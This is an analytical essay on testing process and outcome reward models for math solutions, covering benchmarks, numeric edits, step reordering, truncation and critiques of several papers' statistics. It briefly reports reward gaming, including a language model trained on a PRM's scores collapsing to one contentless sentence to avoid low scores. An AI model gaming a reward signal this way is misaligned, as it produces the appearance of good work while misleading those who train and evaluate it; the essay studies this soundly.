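A reward model has to classify every step as correct or wrong. Its PRMScore is a weighted combination of its F1 scores on correct and wrong steps. Random guessing gets 50, people scored 83.8, and the best openly available PRM at the time, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2.

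The overall score mixes different abilities. The 14 open PRMs averaged 61.5 on steps that contradict known facts, the category closest to a wrong calculation, and 54.4 on steps with missing conditions. They averaged 50.5 on redundant steps, but a model that scores correctness should not penalise these, because a redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong.

Several models also scored poorly because they accepted nearly every step. An 8B RLHFlow PRM correctly judged 95% of correct steps but only 13% of wrong ones. Such figures depend on the score cutoff for accepting a step, which may explain why Song and colleagues report a PRMScore of 65.1 for the 7B Skywork model in one table and 36.2 in another. Each faulty solution in PRMBench comes from a known correct one, so a researcher could avoid the cutoff by measuring how much lower the faulty solution scores.

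ProcessBench, by contrast, contains errors that language models made on their own, in solutions to problems from four datasets. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that inserted errors may not represent natural ones. Their benchmark consists of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps.

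| Model | PRMBench (inserted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) | Hard2Verify, first error (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 65.5 | – | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 74.6 | 75.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 |

(The benchmarks use different measures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on a sample of 394 cases.)

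The 7B Skywork and Qwen models score almost the same on PRMBench, where the errors are inserted, but the Qwen model scores about four times as high on Hard2Verify, where they are natural. Scores on inserted errors therefore predict scores on natural ones poorly, at least on hard problems. The 72B Qwen model falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify for a different reason, since both benchmarks use natural errors. Hard2Verify's problems are harder, and most of its solutions are open-ended proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

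*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest PRMBench score in the table. Its model writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, and it reads the later steps as well as the earlier ones. Part of its training data comes from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results because of this overlap.

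The first stage of GPRM's training also used solutions with inserted errors. This may be why it leads GenPRM-7B, an earlier model, by 7.2 points on PRMBench but only 1.5 on ProcessBench. GPRM's ProcessBench comparison omits the 72B Qwen model, which is much larger and scores higher. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a higher overall ProcessBench score for a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model than for its own method. Outside mathematics, *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same kind of F1 score to nine areas of logical and scientific reasoning.

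### Making a clean numeric edit

A benchmark score doesn't reveal whether a model found an error by calculating, by matching digits or by noticing odd wording. A researcher who wants to know can generate controlled edits:

1. Write the solution as a formula, here distance × 2 × trips, so that a program can compute every step for any values.
2. Draw new values of the same type and size as the old ones. Jeff might walk 2 to 9 miles, but not 300. Keep the number of digits too, because Qwen2.5 models read each digit as a separate token and a longer number would lengthen the input.
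3. Reject values that make the problem unsolvable or absurd.
4. Recompute the right answer, and reject values that leave it unchanged, as 5 miles and 3 trips would.
5. For an error in the solution, decide whether later steps carry it forward.
6. Apply the edits to wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

Whether later steps use the wrong number determines what the test measures. If the solution reads "3 × 2 = 8" and then "6 × 5 = 30", the final answer is still right, and a scorer could find the error by noticing that the 8 and the 6 don't match. If the next step is "8 × 5 = 40", everything after the error is consistent with it, so the scorer has to check 3 × 2. The results of Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the second version will be harder. An outcome reward model should therefore score both versions.

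Most PRMs score a step without using later ones, so "3 × 2 = 8" gets the same score in both versions. That score is the clearest measure of whether the model checks arithmetic. Scores for later steps are harder to interpret because labelling rules differ. Pandit and colleagues count "8 × 5 = 40" as wrong because it derives from a mistake, while many PRMs were trained without labels for steps after the first error.

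Wrong solutions are useful because an edit can make them right. The solution "4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 5 = 40" should score near 0 under Jeff's original problem, but near 1 after the researcher changes the 3 in the problem to a 4. A scorer that lowers its score whenever a familiar problem contains an unusual number would look perfect on correct solutions, but it would not show this rise.

The same materials also measure familiarity. Suppose that Jeff's original problem and solution score 0.95, the 4-mile problem with its own solution scores 0.90, and the 4-mile problem with the old solution scores 0.10. Changing the numbers only in the problem lowers the score by 0.85, of which 0.05 comes from the new numbers themselves and 0.80 from the mismatch. One pair of values proves little, so the researcher should average over perhaps 20 draws per problem. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Tiwari and colleagues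 ran the version with new numbers in both places, so familiarity may explain some unknown part of the drops they report.

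## Reordering the steps

Xu and colleagues did not test the effect of reordering steps, although they write in their abstract that "disrupting the reasoning flow" significantly changes reward scores. The edit they call question shuffling swaps whole problems between solutions and leaves the steps of each solution in place. Their other edits change numbers or cut text.

A reordered solution has the same sentences, numbers and length as the original. Only some orders break the argument, so a researcher has to identify those before scoring any solutions.

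### Permitted and forbidden orders

The researcher first splits the solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and builds a dependency graph by recording which earlier steps each one uses. She then samples new orders in which every step still comes after the steps it uses. As a separate condition, she scores random orders that ignore the graph.

Jeff's three-step solution is too short for this, because each step uses the one before it and only the original order is permitted. Suppose that on Sundays he also runs 4 laps of a 2-mile loop, and the problem asks how many miles he covers in a week:

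1. There and back is 3 × 2 = 6 miles.
2. Five round trips are 6 × 5 = 30 miles.
3. The Sunday laps are 4 × 2 = 8 miles.
4. Together that is 30 + 8 = 38 miles.
5. The answer is 38.

Step 2 uses step 1, step 4 uses steps 2 and 3, and step 5 uses step 4. Step 3 uses only the problem, so it can go anywhere before step 4. Of the 120 possible orders, only three, including the original, put every step after the steps it uses.

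| Order | Status | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Original | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | Permitted | 0.8 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | Permitted | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | Forbidden: uses the 6 before deriving it | 0.8 |
| 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 | Forbidden: a random order | −0.2 |

Kendall's τ measures how closely a new order of steps matches the original. It is the share of step pairs that keep their relative order minus the share that reverse it.

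The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Both swap two neighbouring steps, so the text moves equally far, but only the fourth puts a step before one it depends on. If both swaps lower the score by the same amount, the model is probably reacting to an unusual order. If only the fourth row's swap lowers it, the model may be using the dependencies between steps.

If neither swap changes the score, the model may not use order at all. Some older metrics cannot use it because of how they are calculated. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines one that compares each step with the most similar sentence in the problem and averages the results, so every order gets the same value. Such a metric would pass any test that uses only permitted orders.

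When shuffling steps at random, the researcher should keep the line with the final answer last, because otherwise a PRM's last score comes from some other step. The researcher should also remove step numbers and words such as "first" and "then", since a reward model could lower its score just because these are out of order. Shihab and colleagues leave such words in the worked example of their test, so after the swap the solution opens with "Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4" and the step beginning "First" comes second.

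### Finding the links

For long solutions, a language model can draw the dependency graph. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) counts one step as dependent on another if it uses that step's conclusion as a premise. The prompt instructs the model to list only direct links, give each a confidence between 0 and 1, and leave out any below 0.3.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, use a stricter definition. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it. They measured how well language models find these premises:

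| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |

Recall is the share of true links that the model finds, and precision is the share of its links that are true. Recall matters much more for reordering, because a missed link can let a broken solution into the permitted group, while a false link only rules out some harmless orders. If a MATH solution has ten links and a model misses them independently, GPT-4o would find all ten only about a third of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B about 72% of the time. A missed link does no damage if the new order happens to respect it.

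Shihab and colleagues track variables instead, so a step defining x can't move after a step that uses x. This works well for algebra. But in a word problem like Jeff's, the intermediate results have no variable names, so the method could miss the link between "6 miles" in step 1 and "6 × 5" in step 2.

### The reordering results in EST-PRM

Shihab and colleagues took 400 problems from MATH-500, 400 from GSM8K and 200 from PRMBench. Llama 3 70B wrote five solutions to each problem. Filtering left 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions, about half of them deliberately corrupted. Five PRMs and a prompted judge scored the solutions before and after reordering. The judge was a Llama 3 8B model told to output 1.0 if every step is correct and 0.0 otherwise.

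The table shows the drop in the correlation between score and correctness when the steps are reordered, with 95% confidence intervals. The fourth column gives this drop divided by the original correlation.

| Model | Original correlation | Fall after reordering | Share lost | Solutions gaining over 10% in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.152 ± 0.038 | 40% | 32.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.115 ± 0.029 | 28% | 30.2% |
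| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.049 ± 0.014 | 12% | 15.1% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.035 ± 0.011 | 8% | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.014 ± 0.009 | None | 1.4% |
| Prompted judge | 0.340 | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 4% | – |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork clearly lost more correlation than the others. RLHFlow's correlation was already low, so it had little to lose. The judge's small loss is partly due to its format. It reads the whole solution before answering and can give only two scores, so a slight change in its assessment doesn't change the score.

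Shihab and colleagues suggest that the per-step scores of Math-Shepherd and Skywork mix a step's content with its absolute position. But their results probably overstate the effect of a typical permitted order, because they didn't draw the orders at random. They used three strategies: reversing the steps where the graph allows it, moving the permitted step with the highest PRM score to the front, and moving that step to the back. The last two use the PRM's own scores to look for orders that affect those scores.

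### A correct scorer could lose correlation too

The aggregation rule is a bigger problem. Recall that Shihab and colleagues average step scores, and that a harmless swap can change a correct scorer's mean. It can also weaken the correlation with correctness. Suppose that Jeff's first step says 3 × 2 = 7 and the later steps carry the error forward to an answer of 43. Suppose also that the model used to complete partial solutions makes no mistakes of its own and never repairs an earlier one. A correct scorer that estimates the chance of success then gives these step scores:

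| Solution | Original order | Sunday laps first | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends in 38 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, ends in 43 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the laps first, the wrong solution has no error yet after one step, so that step should score 1. This raises the wrong solution's mean score but not the correct one's. Over many solutions, with errors delayed by different amounts, this would lower the correlation even though every step score is correct. The wrong solution's last score and minimum score are 0 in both orders.

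Moving a high-scoring step to the front tends to delay the error, while moving one to the back can make it appear earlier, so the net effect of reordering depends on the mix of these moves.

Math-Shepherd and Skywork may have had the largest losses because both estimate the chance of success, while the Qwen model is meant to find the first error. It is less clear how reordering should affect the mean score of a PRM like Qwen's. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish steps that contain a mistake from steps that are valid but inherit one, which they call accumulation errors. A scorer that followed the graph would mark the Sunday laps step as correct wherever it appears, so its mean would be 0.2 in both orders. But the training labels for such PRMs usually stop at the first error, so a real one has never learned how to score the laps step when it follows a mistake.

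Repeating the experiment with the last score for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and the minimum score for Qwen, would show how much of the loss comes from averaging.

### Random noise or a shift in one direction

Shihab and colleagues explain the lost correlation with a theorem. Let S be the original score, Y the correctness label, and S′ = S + η the score after reordering. If the change η averages zero and is uncorrelated with both Y and S, then

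$$\operatorname{corr}(S', Y) = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_{S'}}\,\operatorname{corr}(S, Y), \qquad \sigma_{S'} = \sqrt{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_S^2}$$

where σ_S, σ_η and σ_S′ are the standard deviations of S, η and S′. The proof is short. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Noise unrelated to correctness leaves the covariance unchanged but increases the standard deviation of the score, so the correlation shrinks.

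For example, suppose the original correlation is 0.40 and σ_S is 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1875 raises the standard deviation of the scores to 0.3125, and the correlation falls to 0.40 × 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.32.

The theorem is correct, but the paper's own figure for Math-Shepherd suggests that it doesn't apply. According to Shihab and colleagues, reordering makes the scores of corrupted solutions drift upwards, while those of correct solutions stay roughly the same. They call this pattern "exactly what Theorem 7 predicts", but it is the opposite, because a change that raises only the scores of wrong solutions is correlated with Y. The covariance therefore falls, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

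A shift of this kind needs to be much smaller than random noise to do the same damage. When half of the solutions are correct, the correlation equals the gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong solutions, divided by 2σ_S. With means of 0.70 and 0.50 and a σ_S of 0.25, that is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Two different changes could bring it down to 0.24, a loss similar to Math-Shepherd's:

| Change | Size needed | Effect of averaging over four orders |
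|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to correctness | Standard deviation of 0.33, more than the original spread | Correlation recovers to 0.33 |
| Wrong solutions rise, overall spread unchanged | 0.08 | Correlation stays at 0.24 |

Based on the last column, a researcher could distinguish independent noise from a consistent shift by scoring each solution in several permitted orders and averaging the results. Averaging over more orders reduces the noise but not the shift. Reporting the signed change separately for correct and wrong solutions would be even simpler, but Shihab and colleagues do this only in the figure.

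For Math-Shepherd's actual loss, from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need a standard deviation 1.33 times that of the original scores. Another of their results makes this unlikely. They tried a detector designed to flag any solution that scores below the lowest 5% of unedited ones. If scores were normally distributed and reordering added that much noise, the detector would flag about 16% of reordered solutions. It flagged almost none. (This could also happen if many low scores were tied at the threshold.)

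Before reordering, the average scores of correct and corrupted solutions differ by only about 0.8 standard deviations, so the two groups would overlap heavily if their scores were roughly normal. Shihab and colleagues nevertheless describe them as well separated.

If wrong solutions do rise, the cause could be either averaging or a real dependence on position. A researcher could test position directly by putting the error in the step that is free to move, such as "The Sunday laps are 4 × 2 = 9 miles", which can come first, second or third without breaking a link. In Gadetsky and colleagues' formulation, a PRM gives a probability to each possible position of the first error, so a correct PRM's probability should move with the step. A PRM that keeps giving the third position the highest probability is responding to position.

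### Missing and invalid controls

Shihab and colleagues say they reordered steps randomly without restriction as a control, to check that their permitted orders expose a specific weakness and don't merely confuse the PRMs. They report no result for this control in the main text or the appendix. Readers therefore can't tell whether Math-Shepherd loses more when an order breaks the argument than when it doesn't, and that comparison is the main reason for building a dependency graph.

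They do report their other control, which inserted neutral filler text. It lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012 ± 0.005, which they call statistically insignificant. But if ±0.005 is a 95% interval, like those they give for their main results, the range is 0.007 to 0.017, which excludes zero. If it is a standard error, the drop is 2.4 standard errors from zero. Either way, the drop is significant at the 5% level, though it is less than a tenth of the reordering effect.

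The permitted orders were not all harmless either, since annotators rejected 11.3% of the reordered solutions, as mentioned earlier. That figure comes from a sample of 500 that covered all three of the paper's edits. The three annotators also found that only 94.1% of reordered solutions kept their final answer. Reordering can't change the text of an answer, so perhaps the answer line sometimes moved and left another number at the end.

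Shihab and colleagues write that they filtered out the invalid solutions, but the annotators saw only a sample of the reordered solutions. If 11.3% of all 5,000 were invalid, about 565 should have been removed, but the final set is only 313 smaller than the original. At least 250 invalid solutions probably remain.

The invalid solutions could explain part of the loss in correlation but not most of it. If none of them had been removed, and Math-Shepherd scored the correct ones among them like wrong solutions, the gap between the two groups would shrink by about 11%. The correlation would fall by roughly 0.04, compared with the observed fall of 0.152.

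### Reordering inside a single step

PRM-BiasBench also has an edit called reordering, but Tiwari and colleagues reorder the text within a single step. In their example, the original step says that Josh has 2 apples and gets 2 more, then gives the total of 4. The edited step gives the total first and then the reason for it. This edit changed the mean score only slightly, by −0.03 for the Qwen PRM (standard deviation 0.08) and by −0.02 for Skywork (standard deviation 0.05).

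This is closer to rewording than to moving steps. A PRM scores a step after reading all of it, so it has the same information in both versions, and no step loses its premise. The small changes therefore don't contradict Skywork's loss of 0.115 in EST-PRM. The two papers also use different rules to combine step scores.

A small change in the mean score, such as Math-Shepherd's rise of 0.021 after its steps were moved, does not rule out a loss of correlation. The standard deviation of the changes is more informative. If Skywork's original scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would reduce its correlation by just over 1%, so reordering within a step is probably harmless for selection.

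### Scrambled chains of thought

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for reordering over other edits when testing whether a language model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Earlier tests cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, which changes the information in the text as well as its structure. If the answer changes, the model may have been following the reasoning, or it may only have lost a useful fact. Scrambling the steps keeps every fact and changes only the order.

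Their measure is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer a. Let ℓ(s) be the average log-probability per token of a, given the question and the reasoning s, and let s̃⁽¹⁾ to s̃⁽ᴹ⁾ be M scrambled versions of s:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

A frozen copy of the model computes both terms. Yu and colleagues treat each line as a step, use two scrambled versions, and leave out chains with fewer than four steps. They draw orders at random, without a dependency graph, and aim for a Kendall's τ of at most 0.3. That threshold would exclude both of the new permitted orders for Jeff's solution (τ = 0.6 and 0.8). The measure therefore captures the effect of badly breaking the order, but not the effect of harmless changes.

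To show that their measure is less sensitive to content, they took a sentence that gives away the answer and inserted it at different places in the reasoning. They argue that an ideal measure would not depend on where the sentence is inserted.

| Measure | Range over insertion points | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.25 to 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Inserted errors | 0.36 to 0.54 | 1.5 |
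| Scrambling | 0.07 to 0.12 | 1.7 |

The scrambling measure has the narrowest range, but it also has the smallest values. Its values are differences in log-probability, while the other two measures are shares of changed answers. Relative to the size of its values, the scrambling measure varies slightly more than the inserted-error measure. Low values are expected because the revealing sentence is still there after scrambling and keeps the answer likely.

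They found better evidence by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with each measure as an extra reward for correct answers. With two truncation measures, the average chain of thought shrank to 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only correctness was rewarded. Only 27% and 30% of those shorter chains explicitly derived the final answer. With the scrambling measure, chains averaged 1,762 tokens and 74% derived the answer. This fits the argument that truncation measures reward a model for leaving information out of its reasoning.

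The argument applies well to outcome reward models, which read the whole solution before giving a score. If scrambling the steps lowers that score, missing facts and shorter text can't be the reason. The argument also holds for a PRM's last score, as long as the answer stays at the end. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, it stays there automatically because the answer is separate from the reasoning.

Scrambling the steps preserves the content of the whole solution, but it can change the content available for a PRM's earlier step scores, which don't take later steps into account. With the Sunday laps moved to the front, the first score is based on the laps and the second on the laps plus one walk to work and back, so both use different information than they did in the original order. A mean or minimum over steps can therefore change for the same reason that a truncated solution's score does.

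For Yu and colleagues, a large fall is a good sign because it suggests that the model relies on its reasoning. But a reward model that scores final answers correctly would show no fall, and one that scores steps correctly would show a fall only for forbidden orders. Random scrambling produces almost only forbidden orders for a solution like Jeff's. Unless the test also includes permitted orders, it can't show whether a fall comes from a missing premise or from an unfamiliar order.

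## Cutting the solution short

Yu and colleagues preferred scrambling a solution's steps to cutting them because scrambling keeps every fact in the solution, while cutting removes some. Xu and colleagues left the problem in place and removed the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or everything except the boxed final answer. For the PRMs, the score of a cut solution is the score of its last remaining step.

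### Results of the three cuts

Deleting the problem changed the scores of the 1.5B Skywork PRM very little. Removing half the steps changed them more, often most when the last half was removed. Leaving only the answer changed them more than any other cut, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Removing the first half also changed the ranking of candidates much more than deleting the problem did.

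Xu and colleagues ran best-of-N with half-solutions but not with bare answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the same four collections as before, and the retained gain calculated from those averages. The last column repeats the retained gain after problem deletion for comparison.

| Reward model | N | Unedited | First half removed | Last half removed | Retained gain, first half removed | Retained gain, last half removed | Retained gain, problem deleted |
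|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 4 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| | 16 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 4 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| | 8 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| | 16 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 4 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
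| | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 4 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| | 8 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

(For the 7B Skywork PRM at N = 16 without the last half, Xu and colleagues print an average of 64.5, but their four accuracies average 65.5. With the printed figure, the retained gain would be 0.03.)

The Skywork figures are noisy because the whole gain is at most 3 points. At N = 8 and 16, both models did better without the first half than without the last, but at N = 4 they did better without the last half. Accuracy on single collections also changed erratically. At N = 8, removing the last half raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 84.6% to 87.0% and lowered it on OlympiadBench from 45.3% to 38.8%.

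The Llama models had more accuracy to lose. For the outcome model at N = 8, cutting either half of the steps lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the problem did. Accuracy fell from 35.2% to 32.2% or 32.6%, depending on the half cut, and to 32.2% when the problem was deleted. This doesn't fit Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem matters less than the steps. The comparison is uneven in any case, because a cut leaves half of the steps in place, and the solution restates much of the deleted problem.

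### The algebra of removing the end

Recall that a PRM usually computes rₜ, the score of step t, from only the problem and the first t steps. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the PRM does this in one pass over the solution, with a special marker after each step at which it outputs a score. If a researcher removes everything after step k, the first k scores have the same inputs as before, so they stay the same. Only the solution's overall score can change, and how it changes depends on the aggregation rule:

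- The last score goes from rₙ to r_k, and may rise or fall.
- The minimum now covers fewer scores, so it rises or stays the same.
- The mean changes by (n − k)/n times the gap between the average of the kept scores and the average of the removed ones.

For example, one solution to the version of Jeff's problem with Sunday laps is right, and another has a mistake in step 4, where it adds the two distances. A PRM scores each solution's five steps (the scores here are invented), and the researcher removes the last two steps.

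| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Last score | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.80 |

Under last-score aggregation, the absolute changes are 0.05 and 0.60. Both are differences between scores the PRM had already given to the uncut solutions, so the researcher could have calculated them without cutting anything. The larger change comes from the wrong solution, because the PRM detected the mistake in step 4. Some of the big changes that Xu and colleagues find after removing the last half may therefore be signs that the PRM detects late errors well.

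The rise in the minimum score is also reasonable for a model that scores steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels a partial solution as wrong once it contains an error, so every longer version of it is wrong too. Cutting the end can then remove errors but never add one. The drawback is that a language model can avoid a low score by ending its solution before making any claim that could be wrong. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model on the Qwen PRM's scores, its output collapsed to a single opening sentence with no content.

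This algebra does not apply to outcome reward models, which do not score the half-solution when they score the full one, or to PRMs like GPRM that read later steps before scoring earlier ones.

### How much a correct score should move

A scorer that correctly estimates the chance of success gives a half-finished solution a score of q, the probability that it will end correctly, and gives the complete solution 1 or 0. By the same calculation as for problem deletion, the average absolute difference between the two scores is 2q(1 − q), which is 0.42 when q is 0.7 and 0.5 when q is 0.5. A PRM whose success scores hardly changed on such solutions would be suspect, because it would have to be ignoring the second half.

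A correct scorer would also lose accuracy in best-of-N if the solutions were cut short. Suppose each half of a solution is sound with probability 0.7, independently of the other, and an error in either half makes the answer wrong. A single solution is then right 49% of the time. Given four whole solutions, a correct scorer picks a right one whenever there is one, which is 93% of the time. Given only the first halves, it can almost always pick a sound one, but the second half is still wrong 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 69%. Its retained gain is 0.46, lower than that of either Llama model, even though it makes no scoring errors.

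A researcher needs an estimate of q for each half-solution. Monte Carlo estimation can provide one, and *FunPRM* (2026) describes its use for PRMs that score computer code. With eight completions and a true probability near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, which is too large to check a single score. The researcher can instead group half-solutions by PRM score and compare each group's average score with its average share of correct endings. If half-solutions that score around 0.7 end correctly 70% of the time, the change in the PRM's score after a cut is justified. The same language model should write the completions and the original solutions, since a stronger model would complete more of the half-solutions correctly.

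### What training labels do to step scores

Whether a step score should behave like q depends on the labels used in training. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, with eight completions from each step and with a language model as judge. The two resulting PRMs made different kinds of mistake on ProcessBench:

| Problems | Training labels | Flawed solutions, error found | Sound solutions, accepted |
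|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Completions | 62.3% | 91.2% |
| | Judge | 44.0% | 99.0% |
| OlympiadBench | Completions | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| | Judge | 24.7% | 97.1% |

On olympiad problems, the PRM trained on completions reported an error in 59% of the solutions that had none. This is probably because completions on hard problems often fail even from a correct step, and that step is then labeled wrong. The PRM has learned to predict whether the final answer will be correct, so it gives low scores to good steps in solutions that are likely to fail later.

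Removing the second half of a correct solution to a hard problem should therefore lower the final score from a PRM that predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, but leave the score near 1 for a PRM that judges whether each step is correct. Both results would be consistent with the labels used to train each PRM.

The four PRMs mentioned earlier, whose lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, were Math-Shepherd, the 7B Skywork model and two versions of EurusPRM. The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, trained only on solutions where the completions and the judge agreed on the location of the error, had a much lower share. Wrong solutions alone could give a correct forecaster a high share, because probably more than a third of the individual solutions were wrong. (The most common of the eight sampled answers was right only 66.2% of the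 time on average.)

Zhang and colleagues found that the last score generally suits PRMs trained on completions, but their detailed results are mixed, so the labels don't fully determine which scoring method works best. Best-of-8 accuracy was higher with the last score than with the product for the 1.5B Skywork PRM (65.0% against 64.2%), but slightly lower for Math-Shepherd (64.1% against 64.2%) and lower for two RLHFlow PRMs trained by a similar method (63.9% against 64.2%, and 63.1% against 64.9%).

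### Outcome reward models on half a solution

Outcome reward models train on complete solutions, so their scores for partial solutions might be largely uninformative. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots these scores step by step for two mathematics solutions, and they fluctuate with little relation to which steps are correct. The paper shows only these two cases, and it proposes a rival kind of reward model.

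In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues cut each ProcessBench solution after every step and scored the partial solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model. Its F1 score for finding the first error was 38.9, higher than the scores of Math-Shepherd and the 1.5B Skywork PRM, but about half that of Zhang and colleagues' own 72B PRM. So an outcome model's scores for partial solutions can contain information about errors.

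Research on chat responses supports this. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) found that among responses to the same prompt, scores for partial and complete text were positively correlated. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which tested 50 prompts, the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. Some rise is inevitable because the partial response includes more of the complete one after each block.

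The Llama outcome model's retained gain of 0.75 with the last half of each solution removed is believable, because a language model with one billion parameters wrote the solutions and probably made many of its mistakes early, in the part the reward model still received.

### Leaving only the answer

With every step removed, the reward model receives Jeff's problem and "The answer is 38". It can score this line only by solving the problem, using a memorized answer, or guessing from what the answer looks like.

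Xu and colleagues conclude from the large changes in score that intermediate steps are essential for accurate rewards. But consider a scorer that can't solve any problem and gives each bare answer the share a of such answers that are right. If it scored the complete solutions perfectly, its average absolute change would be 2a(1 − a), by the same argument as before. With the accuracies of the 7B Qwen language model, that comes to 0.08 on GSM8K, 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.48 on OlympiadBench. This scorer would show larger changes on the two harder collections, where Xu and colleagues found the effect most pronounced, simply because it had lost its evidence. (A smaller Qwen model wrote the solutions in their test, so the exact values would differ.)

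Bare answers are more useful for testing whether a reward model recognises correct ones. The researcher pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same problem and counts how often the right one scores higher. If the model can't tell them apart, that will happen 50% of the time. A higher rate could still come from the answers' appearance, since 38 looks more like a textbook answer than 37.6, so the researcher should also score the same pairs without the problem. The model could also have memorised a public benchmark, which the researcher can test for by changing the numbers in the problem and recomputing the answers.

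If the rate stays high after both checks, the reward model could judge a solution by its last line alone, but this doesn't show whether it does so when the steps are present. A rate near 50% means it needs the steps, but it may be using them badly, for instance by rewarding a confident tone.

For a PRM that scores steps, even the right score for a correct answer given without reasoning is debatable, because it depends on how much reasoning a step can skip and still be labeled correct.

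### Removing the opening steps

Removing the start of a solution changes the context of every remaining step, so a PRM has to score them all again. This provides new information about the PRM, which removing the end does not, but it changes several things at once.

Without its first two steps, Jeff's solution opens with the Sunday laps and then adds 30 + 8 without having derived the 30, which a reader can still work out from the problem. The loss is often more serious in algebra. If the missing half began with "Let d be the distance to the park", every later d is undefined, and a PRM is right to lower its score for those steps. The text is also half as long, and it may open with "Therefore" or "Step 3", which few solutions in the training data would do.

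Xu and colleagues interpret the disturbed rankings after this cut as evidence that the reward model relies on complete reasoning, but any of these side effects could have contributed. Shorter wording probably explains little of the change. When Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make steps more concise, the mean score fell by only 0.01 for the Qwen PRM and 0.04 for Skywork, though that edit removed only a few words rather than half the solution. Missing premises are easier to test, because the researcher can replace the deleted steps with one line, such as "The round trips come to 30 miles", and see how much of the lost score returns.

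### Adding steps that contribute nothing

Shihab and colleagues made the opposite edit, lengthening solutions with lines such as "Let me restate what we have so far", each followed by a paraphrase of earlier steps. Annotators rejected 3.6% of the padded solutions they checked, a much smaller share than for the reordered ones.

Suppose that a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and that the researcher inserts m steps with an average score of r̄_ins. For a PRM whose step scores are averaged, Shihab and colleagues derive the change in the solution's score:

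$$\Delta S = \frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar{r}_{\text{ins}} - \bar{r}\right)$$

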